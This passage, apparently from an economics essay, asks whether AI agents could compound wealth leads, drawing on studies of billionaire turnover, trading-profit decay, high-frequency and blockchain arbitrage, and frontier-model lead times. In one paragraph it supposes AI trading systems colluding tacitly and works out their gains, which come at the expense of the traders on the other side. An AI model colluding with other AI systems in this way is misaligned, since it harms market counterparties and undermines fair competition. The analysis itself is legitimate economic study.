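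At the 1980s value of ζ, the fortune at rank 50 is about 1.5 times the one at rank 100, and at the 2010s value it is about 1.6 times. Given those gaps and the size of the yearly swings, a rough calculation gives someone at rank 100 about an 8% chance of reaching the rank-50 level within a year in the 1980s, and less than a 2% chance in the 2010s. Leaders may therefore have become harder to displace without getting any better at defending their position, because their lead had grown large compared with a typical year's luck.

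### How much of the turnover is competition

Gomez offers some evidence that rivals play a part. People who enter the top group tend to innovate more than the people they displace, and most displacement happens within industries rather than between them. This would happen if, for example, a better retailer took an older retailer's customers. But it could also happen if the two retailers were in different markets and one grew faster without harming the other.

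Shifts between industries also change who is on the list. In Korom and colleagues' data, finance was the main source of wealth for 4.6% of the list in 1982 and 20.7% in 2012. Computer technology rose from 3% to 12%, while energy fell from 21.8% to 9.8% and real estate from 17.2% to 7.3%. Across all sectors, the net shift was about 38% of the places on the list. A hedge fund manager can replace an oil heir without anyone copying the oil business or undercutting its prices.

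A comparison by Arnott and colleagues is more informative about competition. They imagine an investor who in 1982 put 60% of a fortune into American shares and 40% into bonds, spent nothing and paid no tax. By 2014 the investor would have had 28 times as much money. The original Forbes families averaged a sixfold gain, and even the 69 surviving families had only a 13-fold gain.

Competitive erosion alone can't account for this shortfall, because even full erosion leaves the normal return, which an ordinary portfolio earned throughout. To do worse, a family has to take money out or lose it. Rivals can cause some of the losses. A founder's shares are priced on the company's expected future earnings, so if a rival copies the product sooner than investors expected, the founder's fortune immediately loses years of expected profit. But such a loss depends on having most of one's wealth in a single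 company. Richard Adams, who appears in Zheng's data, reached rank 174 with $1.4 billion during the technology boom and fell off the list when the bubble burst.

Arnott and colleagues list ten ways in which rich families lose wealth, including low returns, investment fees, taxes, gifts, estate battles, children and spending. To illustrate the combined effect, they assume, without measuring it, that each costs 1% a year, which would turn a 5% return into a 5% annual loss and halve a fortune every 14 years. Most of the ten have nothing to do with rivals, and several would not apply to an AI agent.

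| Cause of decline | Would it affect an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Rivals copy, undercut or outbid | Yes |
| Too much wealth in one business | Yes, unless the agent diversifies |
| Spending | Only if its owner withdraws money, since it has no need to consume |
| Gifts | Only if its task or its owner requires them |
| Taxes on income and gains | Yes, through whoever legally owns the assets |
| Fees, lawsuits and poor investment decisions | Partly, since it may need fewer advisers but can still choose badly |
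| Death, estate tax and division among heirs | No, as long as it keeps running |
| A rising entry threshold | Yes, but this lowers its rank and not its wealth |

Computing costs are not on the list because they are business expenses, which the agent's return already takes into account.

### What an agent gains by not spending

Suppose an AI agent had held Arnott and colleagues' imaginary portfolio, starting at the 1982 cutoff of $75 million. By 2014 it would have had about $2.1 billion, comfortably above the new cutoff of $1.52 billion. It would have kept its place on the Forbes list for 32 years without any excess return at all. (Arnott and colleagues call the portfolio's 11% yearly return a real one, but it is consistent with their other figures only if it is before inflation, like the cutoffs.)

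At Zheng's rate of 5.7% a year, total household wealth grows about sixfold in 32 years, so the agent's share of it would have grown nearly fivefold. This is an upper estimate. The two studies cover slightly different years, tax would have taken a good part of the gain, and shares and bonds rose partly because yields fell, which can't continue indefinitely.

The normal return cancels out in the compounding formula because the agent's twin also reinvests everything, but it doesn't cancel out when the agent is compared with people who spend part of what they earn. Rivals can erode the agent's excess return by copying its methods, but they can match its saving only by giving up consumption, which people are unlikely to do for long. Other AI agents could easily save as much. They would then keep up with the first agent, and the agents' combined wealth would grow relative to that of human owners.

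There is some evidence that saving has mattered this much among people. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, separated the effects of saving, returns, wages, inheritance, mobility and marriage on American wealth since 1962. Higher saving at the top was the most important reason the share of the richest 1% has risen since the 1980s. Blanchet used repeated snapshots of the population instead of following the same households. Zheng argues that this method can give biased growth rates when some wealthy groups grow persistently faster than others.

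Death and inheritance also reduce fortunes, a loss that an agent would avoid. In Korom and colleagues' model, a member's death raises the risk of dropping off the list about fivefold. Zheng found that the average member has three children. If a fortune is split equally among three heirs every 30 years, each heir's line loses 3.7% a year compared with an owner who never divides it, which more than cancels an excess return of 3 percentage points.

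An agent might copy itself and give each copy some of its money. The original would then seem to decline in a ranking by name, just as the Waltons rank lower individually than they do as a family. If the copies pursued the same aim, their combined holdings would be a better measure of their influence.

Spending, taxes and divided estates also affect concentration among the rich as a group. In Gomez's formula, the top share stays constant only if top fortunes lag behind total wealth by 1.8% a year, and those three are the main forces that could make them lag. AI agents would face fewer of these forces, so the leading agents' joint share could rise further before it stopped.

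Fast copying would also help by reducing how much fortunes vary (ν). Human fortunes vary by 27% a year because many depend on a single company. If rivals matched every discovery so quickly that agents' fortunes varied by 5% a year, luck and displacement would raise the top share by only 0.06% a year.

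## How automated rivals erode trading profits

Automated agents have competed longer in financial markets than anywhere else. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Most major markets are now almost entirely electronic, and programs respond to news within millionths of a second. If fast, capable rivals reliably stop one another from compounding an advantage, trading records should show it.

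### Why some profit remains

Competition can't remove trading profits completely, because informed trading depends on some inefficiency (Meng and Chen, 2026, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*). Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could recover the cost of research. Traders would stop doing it, and prices would drift away from what the assets were worth.

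How much of a price gap remains depends on the cost of research. Suppose a stock is underpriced, and each purchase pushes its price toward its true value in proportion to the number of shares bought. If only one trader notices, that trader buys half the shares needed to close the gap, because a larger order would reduce total profit by raising the price paid for every share. If that trader earns $100, then n traders who notice would each earn 400/(n + 1)² dollars and together leave 1/(n + 1) of the gap open. If the research costs each trader $4, nine traders enter, each just covers the cost, and 10% of the gap remains. If it costs $1, nineteen enter and 5% remains.

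Cheap AI research should therefore leave smaller mispricings for everyone to exploit. But as in contests, an agent with lower costs than its rivals still keeps the difference as profit.

Berk and Green showed in 2004 how a fund's growth can use up a skilled manager's edge. Investors give a successful fund more money, its larger trades move prices further against it, and its return falls. Investors keep adding money until they expect no more than they could earn elsewhere. For example, a manager might beat the market by 4 percentage points on a small sum, lose 0.2 points for every $100 million in the fund, and charge a 1% fee. The fund grows to $1.5 billion, where it beats the market by one point before the fee and only matches it afterward. Its investors earn the normal return, while the manager earns $15 million a year. A fund's ordinary returns to investors are therefore poor evidence that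 its manager has no edge.

An AI agent that trades its own money faces the same size limit. With the same skill, its yearly gain peaks at $20 million, when it has $1 billion in the strategy, and any further wealth earns only the normal return. If it starts with $1 billion and the normal return is 6%, its advantage ratio levels off at 1 + 20/60, or 1.33, even if nobody ever copies it. An agent that starts with $10 million can reach a ratio of about 7, because it can grow for decades before its size greatly reduces its edge.

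This ceiling disappears if the market that absorbs the agent's trades also grows by 6% a year. The $1 billion agent's ratio then rises by 0.02 a year and reaches 2.0 after 50 years. That is still slower than true compounding, in which a permanent 2-point edge would raise the ratio to 2.7 in the same time.

### How far published patterns weaken

Academic journals publish apparently profitable trading strategies on known dates, which provides an unusual way to test the effect of copying. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics that 80 studies had found to predict which shares would do well, such as a company's size or its recent share price gains. For most characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the worst. They compared returns in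 three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time between the end of those years and publication, and the years after publication.

Average returns were 0.58% a month in the original data, 0.40% in the gap before publication and 0.26% after it. Compared with each pattern's own earlier record, McLean and Pontiff found that returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication. Some of the patterns had presumably worked only by chance and would have failed on new data even if nobody traded on them. Chance can explain at most the 26% drop, because traders who read early drafts may have caused part of it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published research.

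So publication removed about 43% of the return that had survived on new data. The study can't show how quickly this happened, because the data after publication cover 13 years for the average pattern, and very different paths would produce the same average. Returns could have dropped by 43% at once and stayed there, or eroded by roughly 9% a year toward zero. For a 10-point edge, the sudden drop would still allow a ratio of 17 after 50 years, while the gradual erosion would never let it exceed 3.

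The evidence that traders caused the decline is fairly good. After publication, people traded the affected shares more and sold short more of the ones with poor predicted returns. The decline was smaller where trading is costly, among shares that are hard to sell quickly or whose prices swing for reasons specific to the company. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies this pattern, which means that part of the remaining return was never available to a trader who had to pay those costs. Some traders may also have found the same patterns without reading the journals, in which case some of the decline attributed to publication would have happened anyway.

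More recently discovered strategies seem to fade further. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* examines the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. The drop in this ratio on new data was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This could mean that more money is now invested in each strategy, or that researchers search harder and publish more flukes. The other characteristics that best predicted the drop, such as the number of operations in a strategy's formula, point to flukes.

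### Shorter opportunities, same prize

Traders can also compete over information that everyone receives at the same moment. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund called SPY both track the S&P 500 share index. When the contract's price jumps, the fund's price briefly lags, and whoever trades first collects the difference. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this trade using data from 2005 to 2011. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit available from it stayed the same.

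The profit did not shrink, because it depends on how far the futures price jumps, and faster traders do not make the jumps smaller. Suppose firm A reacts in 10 milliseconds and firm B in 11, and a jump is worth $1,000 to whoever acts first. If both firms halve their reaction times, the opportunity disappears twice as fast, but A still makes the $1,000. If only B speeds up, to 9 milliseconds, B makes the whole $1,000 instead. Spending on speed can change which firm gets the profit, but it does not reduce the profit or split it between them.

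Budish and his co-authors blame the exchange's rules for the profits from speed. Computers process orders one at a time, so one trader gains by being first even when all of them see the news at once and use the same equipment. The researchers propose collecting orders and matching them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders who react to the same news have to compete on price instead of speed. This would largely eliminate the profits from being first, which years of competition under the existing rules had not done.

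Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured who wins such races. Ordinary market data don't record failed orders, so they don't show who lost. Aquilina and colleagues used a regulator's powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race whenever several orders arrived for the same outdated price and some failed.

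Shares in the 100 largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner was typically 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead of the closest loser, and the average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume. Luck mattered a little, since in about 4% of races the winner's message arrived second but the exchange's computers processed it first. About a fifth of races proved unprofitable within a second.

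Three firms won about 55% of the races and six won 82%. One of the same six was the closest loser in 87%, so they were mostly beating one another by tiny margins. This competition did not spread the winnings more widely. In 48% of trading volume in the races, one of the six bought or sold at an outdated price left on offer by a trader outside the group. The reverse happened in only 11%. The study covered nine weeks, which is too short to show whether the same firms stay in front.

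If the fastest firm closed, the next fastest would take over most of its wins, and slower traders would lose nearly as much as before. Stopping one leader in such a market does little to limit the fast traders' combined earnings.

The profit available from these races is limited, however. Races in London were worth about £132,000 a day, or £33 million a year, before the cost of equipment. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year. A firm that won every race would become very rich, but the available profit would not grow with the firm, because it depends on how often prices jump and how much other traders are offering when they do.

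### Bots that pay to go first

Arbitrage bots on blockchains compete on fees as well as speed. A blockchain records transactions in batches called blocks, and whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions. Many exchanges on blockchains set prices by formula, so a large trade can leave a price out of line with prices elsewhere. Bots compete to correct that price and offer a priority fee to go first. People in the industry call profit that depends on transaction order *maximal extractable value*, or MEV.

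Even when only the winning bot pays its fee, it keeps no more than its advantage over the next-best bot, the same limit as in an all-pay auction. If an opportunity is worth $100 to one bot and $90 to its closest rival, the winner pays just over $90 and keeps just under $10. The fee goes to whoever orders the transactions, and the trader whose order created the opportunity gets none of it back.

A few firms dominate arbitrage between exchanges on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, and conventional crypto exchanges. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 major searchers, the firms that run arbitrage bots, extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades, or about $32 per trade. Three of them accounted for roughly three quarters of the total, and concentration was increasing.

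Some searchers worked exclusively with one block builder, a business that assembles blocks and bids for the right to have them used. These searchers kept lower margins than the others and passed most of their gains to the affiliated builder, sometimes making a net loss themselves. The money helped the builder outbid other builders, which also depend on such income. These searchers' low profits therefore do not by themselves show that rivals had eroded their edge.

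On BNB Smart Chain, which produces blocks at shorter intervals, a few businesses became even more dominant. In *MEV in Binance Builder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced arbitrage there from April 2025 to February 2026. Within months, two builders were producing over 87% of blocks and taking about 90% of MEV profits. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to an approved list of builders, which is a barrier to entry, and partly to the short interval itself. With less time between blocks, a slightly slower rival's transactions arrive too late.

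*The Origins of MEV*, a broader study of 360,026 arbitrages in March 2026, also found heavy concentration, with the top 1% of arbitrageurs taking 80% of the value. The study identifies arbitrageurs by blockchain address, and one owner can use several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher.

Where failed attempts cost little, bots can also attempt trades repeatedly without knowing whether an opportunity exists. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, found that such bots accounted for 23% of arbitrage activity on Base, a low-cost network connected to Ethereum, between June 2025 and February 2026, but produced 95% of the spam and used 20% of the network's processing capacity. Much of the bots' spending on these attempts resembles losing bids in a contest where every bidder pays, because it reduces the total profit from arbitrage without earning any.

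The bots that try most often don't necessarily win most often. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) counts transactions that changed nothing on the blockchain, most of them failed attempts. On the Optimism network, the five largest speculative bots made nearly 45% of the arbitrage transactions that changed nothing but only 14% of the successful ones. On Base, the five largest bots' shares were nearly 15% and 1.5%.

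The operators of a network can change how bots compete. After Base changed its block timing and raised its minimum fees, spam took up less of the network, the guessing bots paid higher priority fees, and more of the network's revenue came from successful arbitrages, according to Wu and Öz. Arbitrum, another Ethereum network, is going further toward open bidding. Its members voted on 23 September 2026 to order transactions by priority fee (*Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, 2026). Such bidding can leave each bot with less to reinvest, but someone else receives the money. An AI agent that also owned the builder or controlled the network's ordering would be paying the fees to itself.

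### When AI traders find the same signals

AI trading systems often learn from the same prices, news and company filings, so they may discover the same patterns. Meng and Chen model what happens as more institutions adopt them. The half-life of a signal, the time it takes to lose half of its excess return, is

h = ln 2/(θ + δ)

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the additional rate due to AI trading. The value of δ rises with the number of institutions using AI and with the correlation between their signals. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, which gives a half-life of 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and the correlation is 0.6, the half-life falls to 18 months.

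These half-lives correspond to erosion rates of about 13% and 37% a year. For a 10-point edge with no lasting part, the ceiling on the advantage ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.3. In Meng and Chen's formula, each new adopter shortens the half-life by less than the one before, although they describe the effect as accelerating. If the price impact of trades stays constant, the first half of that adoption cuts the half-life from 58 months to 27, and the second half cuts it only from 27 to 18.

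This is a theory, and Meng and Chen's evidence doesn't test it. In their simulation, the median quantitative fund's excess return fell from 3.6% to 1.0% a year, but they had calibrated the simulation to a fall in half-life from 60 months to 18. They base the rate without AI on McLean and Pontiff, who measured average returns before and after publication but didn't estimate a half-life. That rate already includes the effect of human traders copying published research.

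The model also allows new mispricings to appear, such as when investors sell shares at year-end for tax reasons. A signal weakens only if AI traders exploit it faster than such events renew it, and traders who abandon a weak signal then crowd into the others. In the resulting equilibrium, institutions spend heavily on AI and, according to Meng and Chen, earn nothing extra after costs. But they assume that costs differ between institutions, and their condition requires only the adopter with the highest costs to break even. Those with lower costs would still make a profit.

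A test with real prices is more informative, though it also has problems. In *Trading with the Devil*, Zhang (2025) used TimesFM, Google's general-purpose model for forecasting data over time. Zhang retrained it every week on the latest 12 months of prices and simulated trading on its forecasts (a backtest). From early 2023 to early 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio declined steadily, as did Zhang's estimate of the best ratio anyone could have achieved with the model.

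Zhang suggests that prices came to reflect the model's signals as more traders adopted such models. However, the decline began before TimesFM was public and did not change noticeably when either of the model's two versions came out. Other traders using similar methods, or a change in market conditions, would explain this better than people copying TimesFM itself. The price data also start in January 2023, so it is unclear how tests in that year could have trained on the preceding 12 months.

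The backtest assumes that every order is filled at the next available price. In a real market, a faster trader might take that price first, and a large order would move the price. The results therefore show whether the forecasts contained useful information, but not how much money an agent could have made from them or how large it could have grown before its own trades eliminated its advantage.

More capable models did not have a clear advantage in Zhang's tests either. The estimated best Sharpe ratio was 3.87 for the newer TimesFM and 3.44, with a wide margin of error, for an LSTM, an older and much simpler type of neural network. Two of the five pretrained models scored below the LSTM by more than that margin. Within one family of models, larger versions earned more with less risk but took longer to produce a forecast. The forecasts were most useful over a tenth of a second and became less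 useful within a few price updates, so a better forecast can be worth less if it arrives late.

Strategies built on the same pretrained model had similar risks and returns, which fits Meng and Chen's assumption that AI systems find related signals. But similar results do not prove that the strategies made the same trades.

If rivals do make the same trades as the leader, they can cost it some of the wealth it has already gained. In August 2007, several quantitative funds sold similar holdings at the same time. According to Meng and Chen, Khandani and Lo documented extreme losses as each fund's sales lowered the value of what the others held. An agent that had borrowed to hold assets worth five times its own wealth would lose half of that wealth if those assets fell by 10%. A crowded sale can therefore reverse a lead, whereas ordinary erosion only stops it from growing. The sale would also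 hurt the rivals, so an agent that had borrowed less than they had could come out further ahead.

Learning traders might instead limit their competition. Meng and Chen cite 2025 work by Dou and colleagues as showing that AI systems can collude tacitly. Collusion usually raises the colluders' returns, although Meng and Chen describe it as reducing returns further, which is the effect of crowding. If the nine informed traders in the earlier example bought less, so that together they traded like a single trader, each would earn $11 instead of $4. A trader that broke the arrangement could earn about $31 on that opportunity, so the arrangement would last only if the others responded by trading more aggressively afterwards. While it lasted, half of the mispricing would remain instead of a tenth, and the traders on the other side would pay for the colluders' extra profit.

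## How long one AI developer's lead lasts

An AI agent's advantage over other agents depends partly on the model it runs on. If one developer's model stayed well ahead for years, agents with access to it could keep earning more than agents without it. But between February 2024 and June 2026, no model led for as long as four months.

### Seven weeks at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines results from over 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

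These figures treat each model separately, so they overstate how often a company loses the lead. OpenAI's o3-pro reached the top in June 2025, and OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro before Google's Gemini 3 Pro took over in November. Together, the three OpenAI models led for 161 days.

Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points.

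The lead kept changing in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with a score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in a later *Epoch Brief*). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) called it the latest frontier model, although he still mostly used Opus 5.5.

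People who compare the leading models' answers often see little difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found four companies within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard that uses chess-style Elo ratings. At a 25-point gap, people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer only about 54% of the time.

### Time at the top and copying lag

A model stays at the top until another model scores higher, including one from the same developer. The copying lag is the time until a rival has something as good, even if that rival never takes the lead.

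GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI replaced it, but by Epoch's scores, no other developer matched it until Gemini 3 Pro came out, 103 days after GPT-5's release. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, took about eight months to reach the same score. Lags between the largest developers also vary a lot. OpenAI matched Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, while Anthropic took 84 days to match GPT-5.4 Pro.

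Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January to late May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

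The true lag may be longer than four months, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. However, some private tests may overstate the gap because they run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance.

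Lags also differ by skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

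The open-weight lag may not have kept narrowing. AISI warned that open-weight models might not reproduce the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. They used different tests, so the two estimates don't establish a trend.

### What a four-month lag allows

Suppose a better model adds 100 percentage points a year to an agent's growth, and rivals match it after four months. By the copying-lag formula, the agent's advantage ratio reaches

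exp(1.00 × 4/12) = exp(0.33) = 1.4

and then stops rising. The 100 points are only an illustration, and far exceed the excess returns in company accounts. The table gives the ratio for other edges and lags. Fourteen months is the longest that Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which puts the average at seven.

| Extra growth a year | Match after 2 months | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 14 months |
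|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 100 points | 1.18 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 3.2 |
| 300 points | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 33 |

A four-month lag strongly limits how far an agent can compound its advantage if it grows at roughly the speed of a human business, but only weakly if it could triple its money in that time.

These ceilings apply to a single improvement. The leading developers keep releasing better models, so a follower that is always four months behind never catches up with the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) separates the time lag from the current gap in scores, using another index, from Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model then scored 60. If the leader always earns some extra return from that gap in scores, the return belongs to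 f, the lasting part, and the ratio has no ceiling.

If the lead keeps changing hands, no single developer may keep this return, but the leading developers as a group can still pull away from the rest. Suppose three developers each run their own agents and each lead for four months a year, and only the current leader's agents earn the extra 100 points. After five years the three groups of agents are equally rich, but each is 5.3 times as rich as agents that never had a leading model.

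Most agents, however, run on rented models. Once a model is on public sale, the owner of a rival agent can switch to it the same day. The lag between an agent already using the model and its rival is therefore close to zero, even if no other developer can match the model for months. A developer's lead gives an agent a lead only if the owners of rival agents can't get the model or can't afford it.

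### How rivals catch up

Developers learn from what others publish and release. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic was selling a reasoning model by February 2025, just over five months later. Staff who change employers also take methods with them, as engineers did in the early semiconductor industry.

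Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers. This technique, called distillation, lets them copy some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of its research. In late October 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* listed "massive fraudulent distillation" through a flaw in OpenAI's API that the company had fixed.

Distillation may not transfer every ability equally well. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, set a record for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. A rival can learn only from the answers it can obtain, so abilities the leader withholds from customers are harder to distill.

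A rival can also undercut the leader without matching its best model. In AISI's tests, a long cyberattack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack, so the price difference overstates its value for money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Stewart (2026), in another *Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

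Price cuts reduce the developer's return, but not necessarily the returns of agents that use its models. An agent that rents a model gains when the price falls. If its rivals pay the same price, they gain too, so its advantage over them doesn't grow. AI agents as a group still keep more of what they earn.

### What may keep a gap open

A rival that knows how to build a better model still needs the computing power to train and run it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These figures help explain why Chinese developers trail, but they don't show how American companies compare with one another.

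A lead in computing power can shrink quickly when supply is growing fast. The amount of capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly 60% of all capacity ever added dates from the past year, so a rival that secures a large share of one year's chips can make up for a poor start.

A developer can also borrow money instead of earning it first. Mowshowitz mentions a $63 billion debt deal that Anthropic made for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The compounding formula leaves out such borrowing, which helps laggards if lenders believe they can catch up, and helps the leader if lenders prefer to back whoever is ahead.

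Developers can also restrict who uses their strongest models. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before releasing it to the public. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Agents without access stay behind until someone sells or publishes an equally good model.

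Open-weight releases eventually weaken such restrictions. Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Attacks of this kind exploit flaws whose fixes haven't reached users yet. Building them had previously required considerable expertise or special access to a leading model.

A developer can also use a model internally before releasing it. If its own agents use the model for four months before release and rivals match it four months after, the lead lasts eight months. With 100 points of extra growth, the ratio is then 1.95, compared with 1.4 for a four-month lead. But rivals may have unreleased models of their own, so the true lag between developers could be no longer than the public one. Agents that depend on public models would still face the whole delay.

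### AI that speeds up its maker's research

A developer could keep its lead if its best model helped it build the next one faster than rivals could copy. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Raj (2026) reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts of a task under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

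Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and they measure who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. Even if the 26% took no time, the overall speed-up would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, unless AI also sped up the other 74%. In its system card from the same month, a safety and capability report on a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

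More recent evidence points to faster progress. On 7 November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators considered Anthropic's pace to have doubled. Fable 5.2's record followed two days later and was above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the record is just one data point. A newsletter report and one high score do not establish that research automation caused a lasting acceleration, but they make the September finding a poor guide to the end of the year.

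If only one developer doubled its pace of progress and sustained it, its lead would grow substantially. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the highest ECI score rose at about 16 points a year. A developer moving at twice that pace would gain eight points in six months on rivals that didn't speed up. Eight points is the average gap that Edwards and Emberson found between open and closed models. Each further year would put the rivals another year behind, measured at their own pace. The copying lag would therefore keep growing, and so would the ceiling on the advantage ratio.

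If every leading developer speeds up equally, automation gives none of them an advantage. Stewart mentions OpenAI's rapidly growing internal spending on AI coding, so Anthropic is not alone in using AI this way. Outsiders would struggle to tell which developer was gaining more. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* criticizes Anthropic's June report for not separating the gains from automation from those due to human research and more computing power and data.

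### Revenue grows while leaders change

Leading AI companies have kept growing after losing the technical lead. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. It has since risen to nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. If these reports are right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in a period when Google and Anthropic each took the technical lead at some point.

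A technical lead seems to attract customers, since Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth picked up again after Opus 5.5. But demand has grown fast enough for several developers to expand at once, even as prices fall. Revenue growth also doesn't show that a developer is earning excess returns. These companies spend enormous sums on chips, research and staff, so one can triple its sales and still earn less than the normal return on its capital.

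## Experiments in which people and language models compete for profit

Experiments can show what would have happened with different rivals, which revenue figures, rankings and company accounts can't. The researcher sets each competitor's costs and the value of the prize, works out what full competition would produce, and can run the same game again with other players. The stakes are usually small, though, and the game ends after an hour or a few hundred turns.

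### People spend too much on contests

In a typical contest experiment, subjects spend part of a cash allowance on lottery tickets for a prize and keep the rest. Theory predicts that two equal players will each spend 25% of the prize's value, but people usually spend more. Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 contest experiments in 2013 and found that spending was typically 72% above the prediction. In a 2015 survey, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta reported overspending in other kinds of contest too, including all-pay auctions. Some subjects pay to compete even when the prize is worth nothing, so people probably overspend partly because they enjoy winning.

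Two players who both overspend by 72% together spend 86% of the prize instead of 50%, and each keeps 7% instead of 25%. People therefore have less left to reinvest than the theory implies. Practice tends to reduce the overspending but doesn't usually eliminate it.

Overspending can also hold back a rival that calculates better. Suppose a person always spends 43% of the prize and an AI agent spends whatever maximises its own profit, which is about 23%. The agent wins about a third of the time and gains 12% of the prize on average, while the person gains 23%. The person still makes a profit and so has no need to stop. The agent could match the person's profit by spending 43% too, but then each would gain only 7%.

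### Strangers who find the competitive price

People come much closer to the theory in a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers name asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which he privately told each buyer what one unit of an imaginary good was worth to them, and each seller what a unit cost.

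*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reused one of Smith's markets. The market has 11 buyers, whose values run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers, whose costs cover the same range. The competitive price is $2.00, because six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at that price. Trading at $2.00 produces a total gain of $7.50, split equally between buyers and sellers. Smith's subjects traded at an average of $1.80 in the first round, $1.86 in the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 in each of the last three.

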